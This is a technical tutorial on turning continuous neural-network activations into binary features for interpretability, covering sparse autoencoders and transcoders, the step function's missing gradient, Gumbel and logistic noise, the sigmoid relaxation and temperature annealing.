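# Turning continuous neural activations into binary features: Gumbel noise, sigmoid relaxation and thresholds

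## What a binary feature is and why training it is hard

Neural networks compute with real numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result, called the unit's activation. A language model, which predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), produces thousands of activations per token in every layer, and they can take any value, such as 0.03, 5.7 or −1.2. People who try to interpret neural networks mostly use coarser descriptions, such as whether a text is in Arabic or whether a photograph contains a wing. A binary feature, or presence indicator, fits these descriptions because its value is 1 where the property is present and 0 where it is absent.

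### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The obvious candidate for a feature is a single unit, a neuron, and it is usually a poor one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons, and gives each property a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. On that hypothesis the vector $x$ of a layer's activations is roughly a weighted sum,

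$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any one input, only a few of the strengths should differ from zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such a decomposition. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models, and up to small differences in where the biases go, it computes

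$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has far more rows than $x$ has entries, and each row yields one number, the pre-activation of one feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code $z$. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction of one feature, by that feature's entry in $z$ and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. With $k=2$ and pre-activations of 2.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, $z$ is (2.1, 0, 0.9, 0). A binary version would pass (1, 0, 1, 0) to the decoder instead.

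These dictionaries are wide. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Even at this width, a sparse autoencoder finds a usable set of features, but not the only possible one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

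A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Instead of rebuilding its own input it predicts what some component of the network will output, usually the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block in each layer of a language model that processes every token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

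$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and the last term is a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. (They used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, where later work uses TopK and needs no penalty.) The task is harder than the autoencoder's. The autoencoder receives its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, while the transcoder has to learn both which inputs switch a feature on and what that feature adds to the output. Even so, in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which compares the two on a model built so that its true features are known, the transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration.

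On ordinary language models the evidence points the same way. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a second language model write an explanation for each feature and then judge, from the explanation alone, whether highlighted tokens were ones on which the feature fires. For a 160-million-parameter model with $k=32$ the judge was right 74.6% of the time on autoencoder features and 85.4% on transcoder features. The plain transcoder did slightly more damage than the autoencoder to the model's predictions when it took the MLP's place. Adding a direct linear path from input to output,

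$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} ,$$

removed that disadvantage and left the explanations as good as before. This skip-transcoder is the form in which most of the experiments with binary features on language models have been run, by Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*.

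### The case for ignoring strength, and the case against

In all these networks, a feature of strength 10 contributes ten times as much to the output as the same feature at strength 1. An explanation such as "fires on Arabic script" covers only whether the feature is zero or nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that anyone who explains when a feature is active must also explain why it is active to that degree, or claim that the degree doesn't matter. Binarising a feature can make that claim true by construction or show that it is false.

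Another, practical reason is that many features make sense only when they are strongly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeded 5. Quirke and colleagues show a feature that fires inside Python documentation strings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, and in all sorts of unrelated text below that. Across hundreds of features, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations became less accurate as activations got smaller, and that accuracy fell faster for autoencoders than for transcoders. Researchers working on binary features suspect that a continuous feature's exact strength can carry uninterpretable information, which an explanation of when the feature is present would miss.

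The usual tests of a feature check whether it activates, but not how strongly. For the automated interpretability score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a judge predicts whether the feature activates on each held-out text, and the score counts how often the judge is right. The 2024 paper on scaling autoencoders acknowledges in a footnote that its precision and recall metrics also ignore strength, and proposes a more compute-intensive metric that predicts it. Much of the field therefore already evaluates features as if they were binary, even though the decoder uses their real-valued activations.

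However, there is evidence that the strength of an activation sometimes carries information. The weight-sparse transformer of the 2025 paper (a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, trained on Python code) has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on nesting. The magnitude of one of its channels has three distinct levels, for tokens outside any list, inside one, and inside two. This magnitude comes from an average over the preceding tokens, so a very long list dilutes it, and the model then closes nested lists wrongly, as one would predict from the circuit. Encoding the three levels in bits would take two features ("at least one deep" and "at least two deep") instead of one. The same model also has channels whose values grow steadily through the text so that recent tokens get more attention, and a few bits seem like a poor substitute for those.

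The weak, ambiguous activations may also matter less than you would think from the percentages, because larger activations have larger effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues consider this argument strong for their one-layer model but only heuristic for deeper ones. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation does come from Arabic text. If the argument holds, a binary feature that fired on the same tokens would give full weight to doubtful cases that the continuous feature gives little. The threshold would determine how many of those cases the binary feature includes.

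A binary output doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. Bricken and colleagues consider a toy model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron, which responds to more than one property, has the lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This result depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models train on, and they note that the squared-error loss used for autoencoders does not necessarily favor polysemantic neurons.

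### The step function and its missing gradient

Suppose, then, that someone wants the bit. The natural tool is the step function with threshold $\theta$,

$$H_\theta(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } a < \theta. \end{cases}$$

The graph of $H_\theta$ is two flat lines with a jump at $a = \theta$, so the derivative $H_\theta'(a)$ is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where no finite derivative exists.

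Gradient descent trains a network by changing each weight $w$ in proportion to the slope of the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$, with a small positive number $\eta$ as the learning rate. Take one weight $w = 0.4$, an input $x = 1$, a threshold $\theta = 0.5$ and a target output of 1. The pre-activation is $a = wx = 0.4$, which lies below the threshold, so the output is $z = 0$ and the loss $L = (z-1)^2$ is 1. The chain rule gives

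$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 2(z-1)\cdot H_\theta'(a)\cdot x = 2(-1)\cdot 0\cdot 1 = 0 .$$

The weight stays at 0.4 after this and every later update. The output is as wrong as it can be, and a change of 0.1 would correct it, but the gradient reflects neither fact.

If we replace the step with a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ with $u = a - \theta$, the output is about 0.475 and the slope is about 0.249. The gradient is then $\frac{dL}{dw} \approx -0.26$, and one update with $\eta = 0.5$ raises the weight to about 0.53. This is above the threshold, so the original step function would now correctly return 1.

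Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, say this defect is why the field moved early on from hard-threshold neurons to sigmoid ones. They also explain why changing each weight separately and measuring the loss is impractical. With $N$ weights, it takes about $N$ times as much computation as getting all the gradients in one backward pass. And if a weight affects the loss only through a hard threshold, a change too small to move any pre-activation across that threshold leaves the loss the same.

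In a sparse autoencoder with a step after TopK, the encoder comes before the step and gets no gradient through it, so it would stay at its random starting values, even though its weights determine what each feature means. The decoder comes after the step, so its gradient is intact, and it would keep fitting directions to the bits it receives. TopK alone doesn't cause this problem, because it passes the pre-activations it keeps through unchanged, with slope 1.

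### From pre-activation to bit

The remedies differ mainly in which stages of a single path they use:

$$a \;\to\; a+\varepsilon \;\to\; s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a+\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) \;\to\; z = H_\theta(s) \;\to\; \text{decoder or classifier}.$$

Some methods first add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the pre-activation $a$. The sigmoid then maps the result to a soft value $s$ between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how steep the sigmoid is, and a low temperature makes it nearly a step. The threshold turns $s$ into a bit, which the rest of the network uses to rebuild activations or choose a label. Some methods train on $s$ and apply the threshold only after training. Others apply the threshold during training too and use the sigmoid's slope in the backward pass, which is called the straight-through estimator.

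Features can be binarised after training or during it. Binarising afterwards tests how much of a network's behaviour remains when features it learned as real numbers are restricted to two values, though those features may never have been suited to the restriction. Only binarising during training lets the encoder and decoder adapt and learn different features, but it requires a replacement for the missing gradient.

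A presence indicator also differs from a learned mask in that it is recomputed for each input, although both come out of a step function and the same gradient tricks train both. To find the part of its model that performs a given task, the weight-sparse paper learns, for every node, a bit that keeps or deletes it, and applies the same bits to all prompts and tokens. Each bit therefore records only whether the task needs the node.

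### How to measure what binarising costs

For reconstruction, the standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar{y}\|^2},$$

where $y$ is the target, $\hat{y}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the targets. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always answering with the mean.

Even a reconstruction with a small error can lose information the model needs, so researchers also replace the model's original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the next-token cross-entropy rises. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 0.1 means that the geometric average of this probability fell by roughly a tenth. Some papers instead report the share of the loss "recovered" relative to setting the activations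 to zero, which makes the reconstruction look better than it is. The autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 using the autoencoder's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

For classifiers, the measure is accuracy, the share of test inputs labelled correctly. The loss in accuracy from binarising is the continuous version's accuracy minus the binary version's.

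Interpretability is harder to put a number on. Quirke and colleagues show a language model 40 texts on which a feature fires, at various strengths, and ask for an explanation. A language model then gets 50 texts with the feature active and 50 without, and has to sort them by the explanation. In the detection task it judges whole texts, in the fuzzing task highlighted tokens. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

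with $TP$ the active cases it recognised, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. With 40 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, $F_1$ is 0.8. The even split makes this look better than it would in ordinary text: if the feature were present in 1% of texts, the same judge would be right in only about 4% of its alarms.

The choice of how to average $F_1$ over features matters a great deal for binary features. The unweighted mean counts every feature equally, while the frequency-weighted mean counts each in proportion to its firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. For example, if nine features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and a tenth fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5, the unweighted mean is 0.86. The weighted mean is only 0.51, because nearly all activations belong to the tenth feature.

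## How Gumbel noise turns a real number into a random bit

A step function gives no gradient because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change its output. If the output is a random bit, the same small change can shift the probability of a 1, and therefore the average loss. For example, a pre-activation of 0.3 might give a 1 on 57.4% of passes through the network, and a pre-activation of 0.4 on 59.9%. To make the bit random, we add noise to the pre-activation $a$ before the step. The threshold can stay at 0, since the encoder's bias can absorb any other value.

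Suitable noise from the Gumbel distribution makes the probability $p$ of a 1 exactly $\sigma(a)$. Statisticians use this distribution to model extremes, such as the largest value in a big sample. With this noise, the pre-activation is the logarithm of the odds, $a = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is why it is called a logit. (All logarithms here are natural.)

### The Gumbel-max trick

A standard Gumbel variable $G$ falls below $x$ with probability $e^{-e^{-x}}$. To sample it, draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, set $u = e^{-e^{-g}}$ and solve for $g$:

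$$g = -\log(-\log u).$$

For $u$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 this gives −0.83, 0.37 and 2.25, so the distribution has a longer tail on the right. Its mean is about 0.577 and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

Now take $n$ options with positive weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, and suppose we want to pick each option with a probability proportional to its weight. It is enough to add an independent Gumbel draw to the logarithm of each weight and take the largest sum:

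$$P\Big(\arg\max_i\,[\log\theta_i + G_i] = k\Big) = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_j \theta_j}.$$

The result is exact for any number of options. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same constant shifts every sum equally and leaves the winner unchanged. A network can therefore output any real numbers as its log-weights. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) cites a 1959 book for the result. That paper and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) made it a standard tool for training networks with discrete parts.

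It isn't obvious why this particular noise should work. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, explain it with a poster session that on average 8 students and 2 professors visit per hour, at random times. The first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. To see this, multiply the density of the first student arriving at time $t$ by the probability that no professor has arrived before then, and integrate:

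$$\int_0^\infty \theta_1 e^{-\theta_1 t}\, e^{-\theta_2 t}\,dt = \frac{\theta_1}{\theta_1+\theta_2} .$$

The waiting time for group $i$ is $E_i/\theta_i$, where $E_i$ is an exponential random variable with mean 1, which can be sampled as $-\log u$. The negative logarithm of the waiting time is therefore $\log\theta_i - \log(-\log u)$, a log-weight plus a Gumbel draw. Since the negative logarithm reverses the order, the earliest arrival has the largest sum.

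### Two options need only one draw

A binary feature has two options, present and absent. Give "present" the log-weight $a$ and "absent" the log-weight 0. The feature is present when $a + G_1 > G_2$, and the Gumbel-max result gives

$$P(a + G_1 > G_2) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + 1} = \sigma(a).$$

Only the difference between the two draws matters. The equation says that $G_2 - G_1$ falls below $a$ with probability $\sigma(a)$, whatever $a$ is. A variable with this property follows the logistic distribution by definition. That distribution is symmetric about zero, so $G_1 - G_2$ follows it too. Setting $u = \sigma(\ell)$ and solving for $\ell$ gives a recipe that needs one uniform number instead of two, which Maddison and colleagues derive in an appendix:

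$$z = H_0\!\left(a + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right).$$

If $a = 0.3$, a draw of $u = 0.7$ gives noise of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. Adding $a$ gives 1.147, so the bit is 1. A draw of $u = 0.2$ gives noise of $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$, the sum is −1.086, and the bit is 0. The bit is 1 whenever $u$ is above 0.426, which happens in 57.4% of draws, matching $\sigma(a) = 0.574$.

Comparing $u$ with 0.426 directly would have produced the same bits. The longer route helps because it adds $a$ to the noise. For a fixed $u$, the derivative of the sum with respect to $a$ is 1, so the step is the only remaining obstacle to a gradient. A sigmoid with a temperature can then replace the step. Researchers call this separation of a random draw into fixed noise and a deterministic function of the parameters the reparameterization trick.

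Some code adds one Gumbel draw to the logit and subtracts another. The blog post *The Gumbel-max trick for the Bernoulli distribution* implements it this way and suggests the method for a layer that records whether a concept is present. The bits have the same distribution either way.

### Noise as pressure towards clear-cut logits

A plain threshold also turns a logit into a bit, but adding noise changes what the encoder learns. Logistic noise has a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt3 \approx 1.81$, so it obscures small differences between logits. If the decoder receives one bit and has to tell whether the logit was 0.3 or 0.5, the chances of a 1 are 57.4% and 62.2%, and the best guess is right only 52% of the time. For logits of −3 and 3, it is right 95% of the time. The encoder therefore has to place logits far apart to transmit information reliably.

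The gradient of the average loss points the same way. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss on some input when a given bit is 1 and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is 0, with everything else held fixed. The expected loss and its slope are

$$\sigma(a)\,\ell_1 + (1-\sigma(a))\,\ell_0, \qquad \sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))(\ell_1-\ell_0).$$

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on $a$. If a 1 gives the lower loss, gradient descent keeps raising the logit and never settles at an intermediate value. The slope does get smaller as the logit rises above 0, because the factor $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$ falls from 0.25 at $a=0$ to about 0.01 at $a=4.6$. For a single bit, one can compute both losses and average them exactly, which Maddison and colleagues consider always better where it is feasible. But 32 bits have about 4.3 billion combinations, so random draws are used instead.

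Noise flips a bit with logit $a > 0$ to 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{a})$, and flips a bit with logit $-a$ to 1 with the same probability. This probability drops below 1% once $a$ exceeds $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, but a sparse dictionary needs a much lower error rate. If 16,384 absent features all had logits of −4.6, about 164 of them would switch on by chance at every token, several times the 32 or so that a typical sparse autoencoder keeps. To bring the expected number of false activations below one per token, the logits would have to be below about −9.7, unless a separate selection step such as TopK limits how many features can be active.

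An encoder can reach such values by scaling up its weights. If the noise is multiplied by a factor $\beta$, the probability of a 1 becomes $\sigma(a/\beta)$, a special case of a result that Huijben and colleagues give for any number of options. Doubling the logits therefore has the same effect on the bits as halving the noise. A penalty on large weights or activations opposes this scaling. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes such a conflict in small recurrent networks, where regularisation drew the neurons towards zero and noise drove them to the flat ends of their activation function. To resolve it, the paper scales the noise with the neuron's previous activity, so that neurons made inactive by regularisation stay inactive. The remaining neurons became almost binary.

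Bigger weights don't help with every input, though. The slope above is for a single input, but all inputs share the same weights. If a property comes in degrees, so that the encoder's weighted sum varies smoothly across the data, the sum will be close to zero for some inputs however large the weights are, and their bits will stay noisy.

### Semantic hashing and Gaussian noise

Researchers used noise to make codes binary about a decade before the Gumbel papers. In *Semantic Hashing*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep autoencoder to compress a document's word counts into a short binary code, for example 32 bits long. The code served as a memory address, so a search engine could find similar documents by looking up all addresses that differed from it in only a few bits. Backpropagation through the autoencoder required real-valued activities in the code layer, but the address had to be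 binary.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 16 to the input of each code unit before its sigmoid. At an input of 0, noise of one standard deviation swings the output between 0.02 and 0.98, making it unreliable for the decoder. At an input of 10, the same noise moves the output only between 0.998 and 1. The code unit therefore transmits information best when its input is large and positive for some documents and large and negative for others. After training, a threshold turned the activities into bits. A histogram of 128 code units on newsgroup postings shows the activities gathered near 0 and 1 after the training stage that used noise. It compares the units before and after the whole stage, not with and without noise, so it doesn't show how much the noise itself contributed. However, Salakhutdinov and Hinton report that noise worked better than a direct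 penalty on intermediate values, and that the results changed little with the size of the noise.

This stage of training passes noisy real values to the decoder, whereas the Gumbel method passes random bits. Semantic hashing does use random bits in an earlier stage, which trains the layers one at a time to find good starting weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues add in their lecture slides, *Deep autoencoders for document retrieval and visualization*, that Krizhevsky later found it easier to use random binary units in the code layer during training.

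Kaiser and Bengio (2018), in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, combined the two. (This is Samy Bengio; Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the 2013 paper on stochastic neurons.) They compressed text into symbols of 16 bits each and gave the symbols to a language model as input before it predicted the text. In training, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each pre-activation and then applied a stretched sigmoid, $\max(0,\min(1,\,1.2\,\sigma(x)-0.1))$, which equals exactly 0 or 1 once $x$ is more than about 2.4 away from zero. The rest of the network received this soft value on half of the forward passes and a hard bit on the other half. Gradients were always computed through the soft value.

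With a step at zero after the noise, the three kinds of noise would act on a logit as follows:

| Noise | Standard deviation | Chance of a 1 at $a=0.3$ | Distance from zero for 1% flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (two Gumbel draws) | 1.81 | 0.574 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian, as in Kaiser and Bengio | 1 | 0.618 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian, as in Salakhutdinov and Hinton | 4 | 0.530 | 9.3 |

For hard bits, logistic and Gaussian noise thus differ mostly in scale and convenience. Logistic noise makes the probability a sigmoid of the logit, and Gaussian noise makes it the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same shape. The difference matters more when the network passes on soft values. Gaussian tails fall off quickly, so unit Gaussian noise followed by a sigmoid concentrates values in the middle of the interval, as Maddison and colleagues point out. For a logit of 0, about 73% of the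 soft values lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% under logistic noise, so a decoder trained on them receives few values close to 0 or 1.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much sending more than one bit would improve the network's performance. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines this for artificial agents that exchange real-valued messages during training and single bits afterwards. In tasks where extra information brought no extra reward, a little Gaussian noise was enough to drive the messages towards 0 and 1. The agents needed more noise when extra information did increase the reward, because they could otherwise encode it by using several distinguishable message levels. Autoencoder features would presumably also need more noise, since a more precise activation nearly always allows a better reconstruction.

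The noise may be unnecessary if training already uses hard bits. Kaiser and Bengio varied the noise's standard deviation in a smaller language model and measured the share of the code's bits that the model used. It was 43.2% at a standard deviation of 1.5, 48.5% at both 1.0 and 0.5, and 45.0% with no noise. They suspect that the method works without noise because half of the forward passes use hard bits. Their method also beat Gumbel noise (55% against 12% in the larger language model), but this is weak evidence about binary features because the Gumbel version had to choose one of 65,536 symbols at a time instead of setting 16 separate bits, and its results depended heavily on tuning.

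### Switching the noise off

An interpreter wants one answer per input, so the usual practice is to drop the noise after training. Kaiser and Bengio set it to zero at inference. The rule that remains is to output 1 if $a$ is positive, which is the same as $\sigma(a) > 0.5$, so each feature takes whichever value the noise would have produced more often. (Other cut-offs are possible. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used 0.1 on the sigmoid's output, because far more of their activities lay near 0 than near 1.)

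This step discards the probability. A logit of 0.3 and a logit of 6 both become 1, although the first gave a 0 on 43% of the training passes and the second on 0.25%. Keeping $\sigma(a)$ alongside the bit would preserve the difference but also bring back the continuous strength that the presence indicator was supposed to remove.

Removing the noise is harmless when a feature's logits are far from zero, but can change the feature completely when they are close to it. Suppose a feature has a logit of −1.4 on a thousand tokens. It is active on about 200 of them during training, but on none without noise. Bengio and colleagues had this problem with gates meant to be open about 10% of the time. They wanted each gate's sigmoid to exceed 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs, but the penalty they used to enforce that rate tended to keep it near 0.1. Rounding would have kept such a gate closed on every input,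 even though its average was right. They added noise to the sigmoid's input, as in semantic hashing, and got better results with a skewed distribution matched to the 10% target than with a Gaussian.

The decoder may also receive codes that were rare in training. If 32 features all have a logit of 0.3, the thresholded code consists of 32 ones. This is the most probable code, but the noise produces it only about once in fifty million draws. In training, some of these features were nearly always off, so the decoder's directions were fitted to partial sums, but at test time it adds all 32 directions.

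One could keep the noise on instead. This is normal for generative models, where the randomness is part of the model, and Maddison and colleagues evaluate theirs with truly discrete random units. For interpretation, the drawback is that the same input can receive different codes on different draws. Two draws for a logit of 0.3 disagree 49% of the time. Even if each of 32 features has only a 1% chance of taking its less likely value on each draw, two draws of the whole code are identical only 53% of the time.

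*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) builds classifiers in which a Gumbel-based gate decides for each input which features the model may use. The aim is to tell users exactly which features a prediction rests on. If the gates were still random at inference, that explanation would hold for only a single pass, and the next pass might use other features. *InterpretCC* uses soft gates in training and hard ones at inference. Fixing the random numbers would make the explanation repeatable, but a bit with a logit of 0.3 would still depend largely on the number drawn for it. Salakhutdinov and Hinton did fix their random numbers for each training document, but only because changing the noise would have disrupted their optimiser.

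## The sigmoid relaxation and its temperature

Even with noise added, the step function has no useful gradient, so a sigmoid takes its place during training. At temperature $\tau$, the soft value is $s = \sigma(a/\tau)$ without noise, and with logistic noise $\varepsilon$ it is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a+\varepsilon}{\tau}\right).$$

Maddison and colleagues call this random number a binary Concrete variable (short for "continuous relaxation of discrete"), and programmers often call it the Gumbel-sigmoid. Many papers use a slope $\beta = 1/\tau$ instead of the temperature $\tau$, so a steeper slope means a lower temperature.

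In the earlier example, a logit of 0.3 plus one noise draw came to 1.147, and with another draw it came to −1.086. The sigmoid turns these sums into the following soft values:

| Temperature | Sum of 1.147 | Sum of −1.086 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.473 |
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.908 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.00002 |

In every row, the left value rounds to 1 and the right value to 0. A sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when its input is positive, and dividing the input by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Hence

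$$P(s > \tfrac12) = P(a + \varepsilon > 0) = \sigma(a)$$

at any temperature, and rounding the soft value gives exactly the random bit that the step would have given. For a fixed encoder, the temperature only changes the soft values that the decoder receives in training and the gradients that flow back.

Without noise, an encoder can cancel any temperature by rescaling its weights, because $\sigma(a/\tau)$ depends only on the ratio $a/\tau$. The temperature then matters mostly early in training, while the weights are still small, or when it falls faster than the weights can adjust. With noise, the encoder can't cancel the temperature, because the temperature divides both $a$ and the noise $\varepsilon$, while rescaling the weights changes only $a$.

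### Steeper in the middle, flatter everywhere else

Write $x$ for the sigmoid's input before the division by $\tau$. The slope of the soft value is

$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{s(1-s)}{\tau},$$

which equals $1/(4\tau)$ at $x = 0$ and shrinks roughly like $e^{-|x|/\tau}/\tau$ far from it.

| Temperature | Slope at $x=0$ | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
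| 0.05 | 5 | 0.00000004 |

The soft value rises from 0 to 1 at any temperature, so lowering the temperature only concentrates the rise closer to the threshold. About 90% of the rise happens within $2.9\,\tau$ of the threshold. For an input at distance $|x|$ from the threshold, the slope is greatest at a temperature of about $0.65\,|x|$, so no single temperature suits all inputs. At $\tau = 0.05$, a feature whose pre-activation is on the wrong side of the threshold by 1 gets almost no correction, just as with the step function. Very high temperatures also weaken the gradient, though less abruptly. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), which studies how errors spread through networks of logic operations, gives the high-temperature approximation $\sigma(x/\tau) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4\tau}$. At $\tau = 100$, the slope is 0.0025 nearly everywhere.

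With noise, the low-temperature gradient doesn't vanish on average, but it becomes erratic. For a logit of 0, the true probability of a 1 rises by 0.25 per unit of logit. We can compare this with the slope of the soft value over many noise draws:

| Temperature | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 | 69 |
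| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 | 575 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 | 6,600 |

At $\tau = 1$ the mean is a third too low. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is almost right, but about 85% of the draws land outside the steep window and contribute little, while the others contribute slopes of up to 2.5. Jang and colleagues describe this trade-off between smooth samples with steady gradients at high temperatures and nearly discrete samples with highly variable gradients at low ones. The gradients are unbiased for the relaxed network at every temperature, but biased for the network with hard bits, which people want to use.

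### Soft values can carry more than one bit

The decoder is a second source of the bias. At $\tau = 10$ the soft value is about $\tfrac12 + x/40$, and a decoder can recover $x$ by subtracting one half and multiplying by 40. The network then has an ordinary real-valued feature confined to a small interval. Rounding destroys the information the decoder was using, so performance drops. This drop is the discretisation gap (Maddison and colleagues call it the integrality gap).

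How much a noisy soft value can reveal depends on the shape of its distribution. For a logit $a$ the density of the binary Concrete variable is

$$p(s) = \frac{\tau\, e^{a}\, s^{-\tau-1}(1-s)^{-\tau-1}}{\left(e^{a}s^{-\tau} + (1-s)^{-\tau}\right)^2}, \qquad 0 < s < 1.$$

If $a = 0$, the height of this curve at $s = \tfrac12$ is $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the curve is flat, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At higher temperatures it has a hump in the middle, and at lower temperatures it is U-shaped, with most samples near the ends. The share of samples within 0.01 of 0 or 1 is 0.02% at $\tau = 2$, 2% at $\tau = 1$, 18% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 77% at $\tau = 0.1$.

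An interior peak in the density is a problem because the encoder can move it by changing the logit. It can centre the peak on 0.6 for one input and 0.7 for another, and the decoder can then distinguish the two inputs. Maddison and colleagues show that at temperatures of 1 or below the density has no interior peak for any logit, and they recommend this range as a conservative guideline. The guideline depends on the noise being logistic. With Gaussian noise, the density falls to zero at both ends of the interval at every temperature, so there is always an interior peak.

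They also tested for the gap by training a network with three layers of 240 binary units to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. They trained it at a range of temperatures and evaluated it with both soft values and random bits. At the higher temperatures, the units settled on intermediate values, and the network did worse with random bits than with soft values. In their main experiments, a fixed temperature of 2/3 worked best for the binary units that encode an input, and they didn't find annealing important.

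Recent evidence is less favourable to fixed temperatures when the sigmoids have no noise. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains soft decision trees, in which a sigmoid at every node sends an input partly left and partly right, and then converts them into ordinary trees with hard branches. At a fixed temperature of 1, this conversion reduced accuracy on a classification task from 90.35% to 83.10%. At a temperature of 100, the sigmoids were almost linear and had near-zero gradients, and sigmoids that were steep from the start didn't learn effectively either. The paper concludes that annealing is necessary. Maddison and colleagues found otherwise, possibly because noise penalises intermediate logits throughout training, whereas training without noise does little to discourage soft branches until the temperature falls. The tasks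 differ too much to be sure.

### Annealing schedules

Annealing starts with a temperature high enough for gradients to reach most inputs and lowers it during training. Ideally, most pre-activations are on the correct side of the threshold, and some distance from it, by the time the sigmoid gets steep.

Jang and colleagues use an exponential decay with a floor,

$$\tau_n = \max\!\left(0.5,\; e^{-rn}\right),$$

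where $n$ is the training step. They update the temperature every 500 or 1,000 steps and choose $r$ from $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ on validation data. The temperature reaches its floor after about 69,000 steps with the smaller value and 6,900 with the larger. The floor keeps the gradient's variance within bounds, but at 0.5 the soft values are still far from binary. Jang and colleagues report that various schedules performed well, and for predicting half-digits they kept $\tau$ at 1 throughout.

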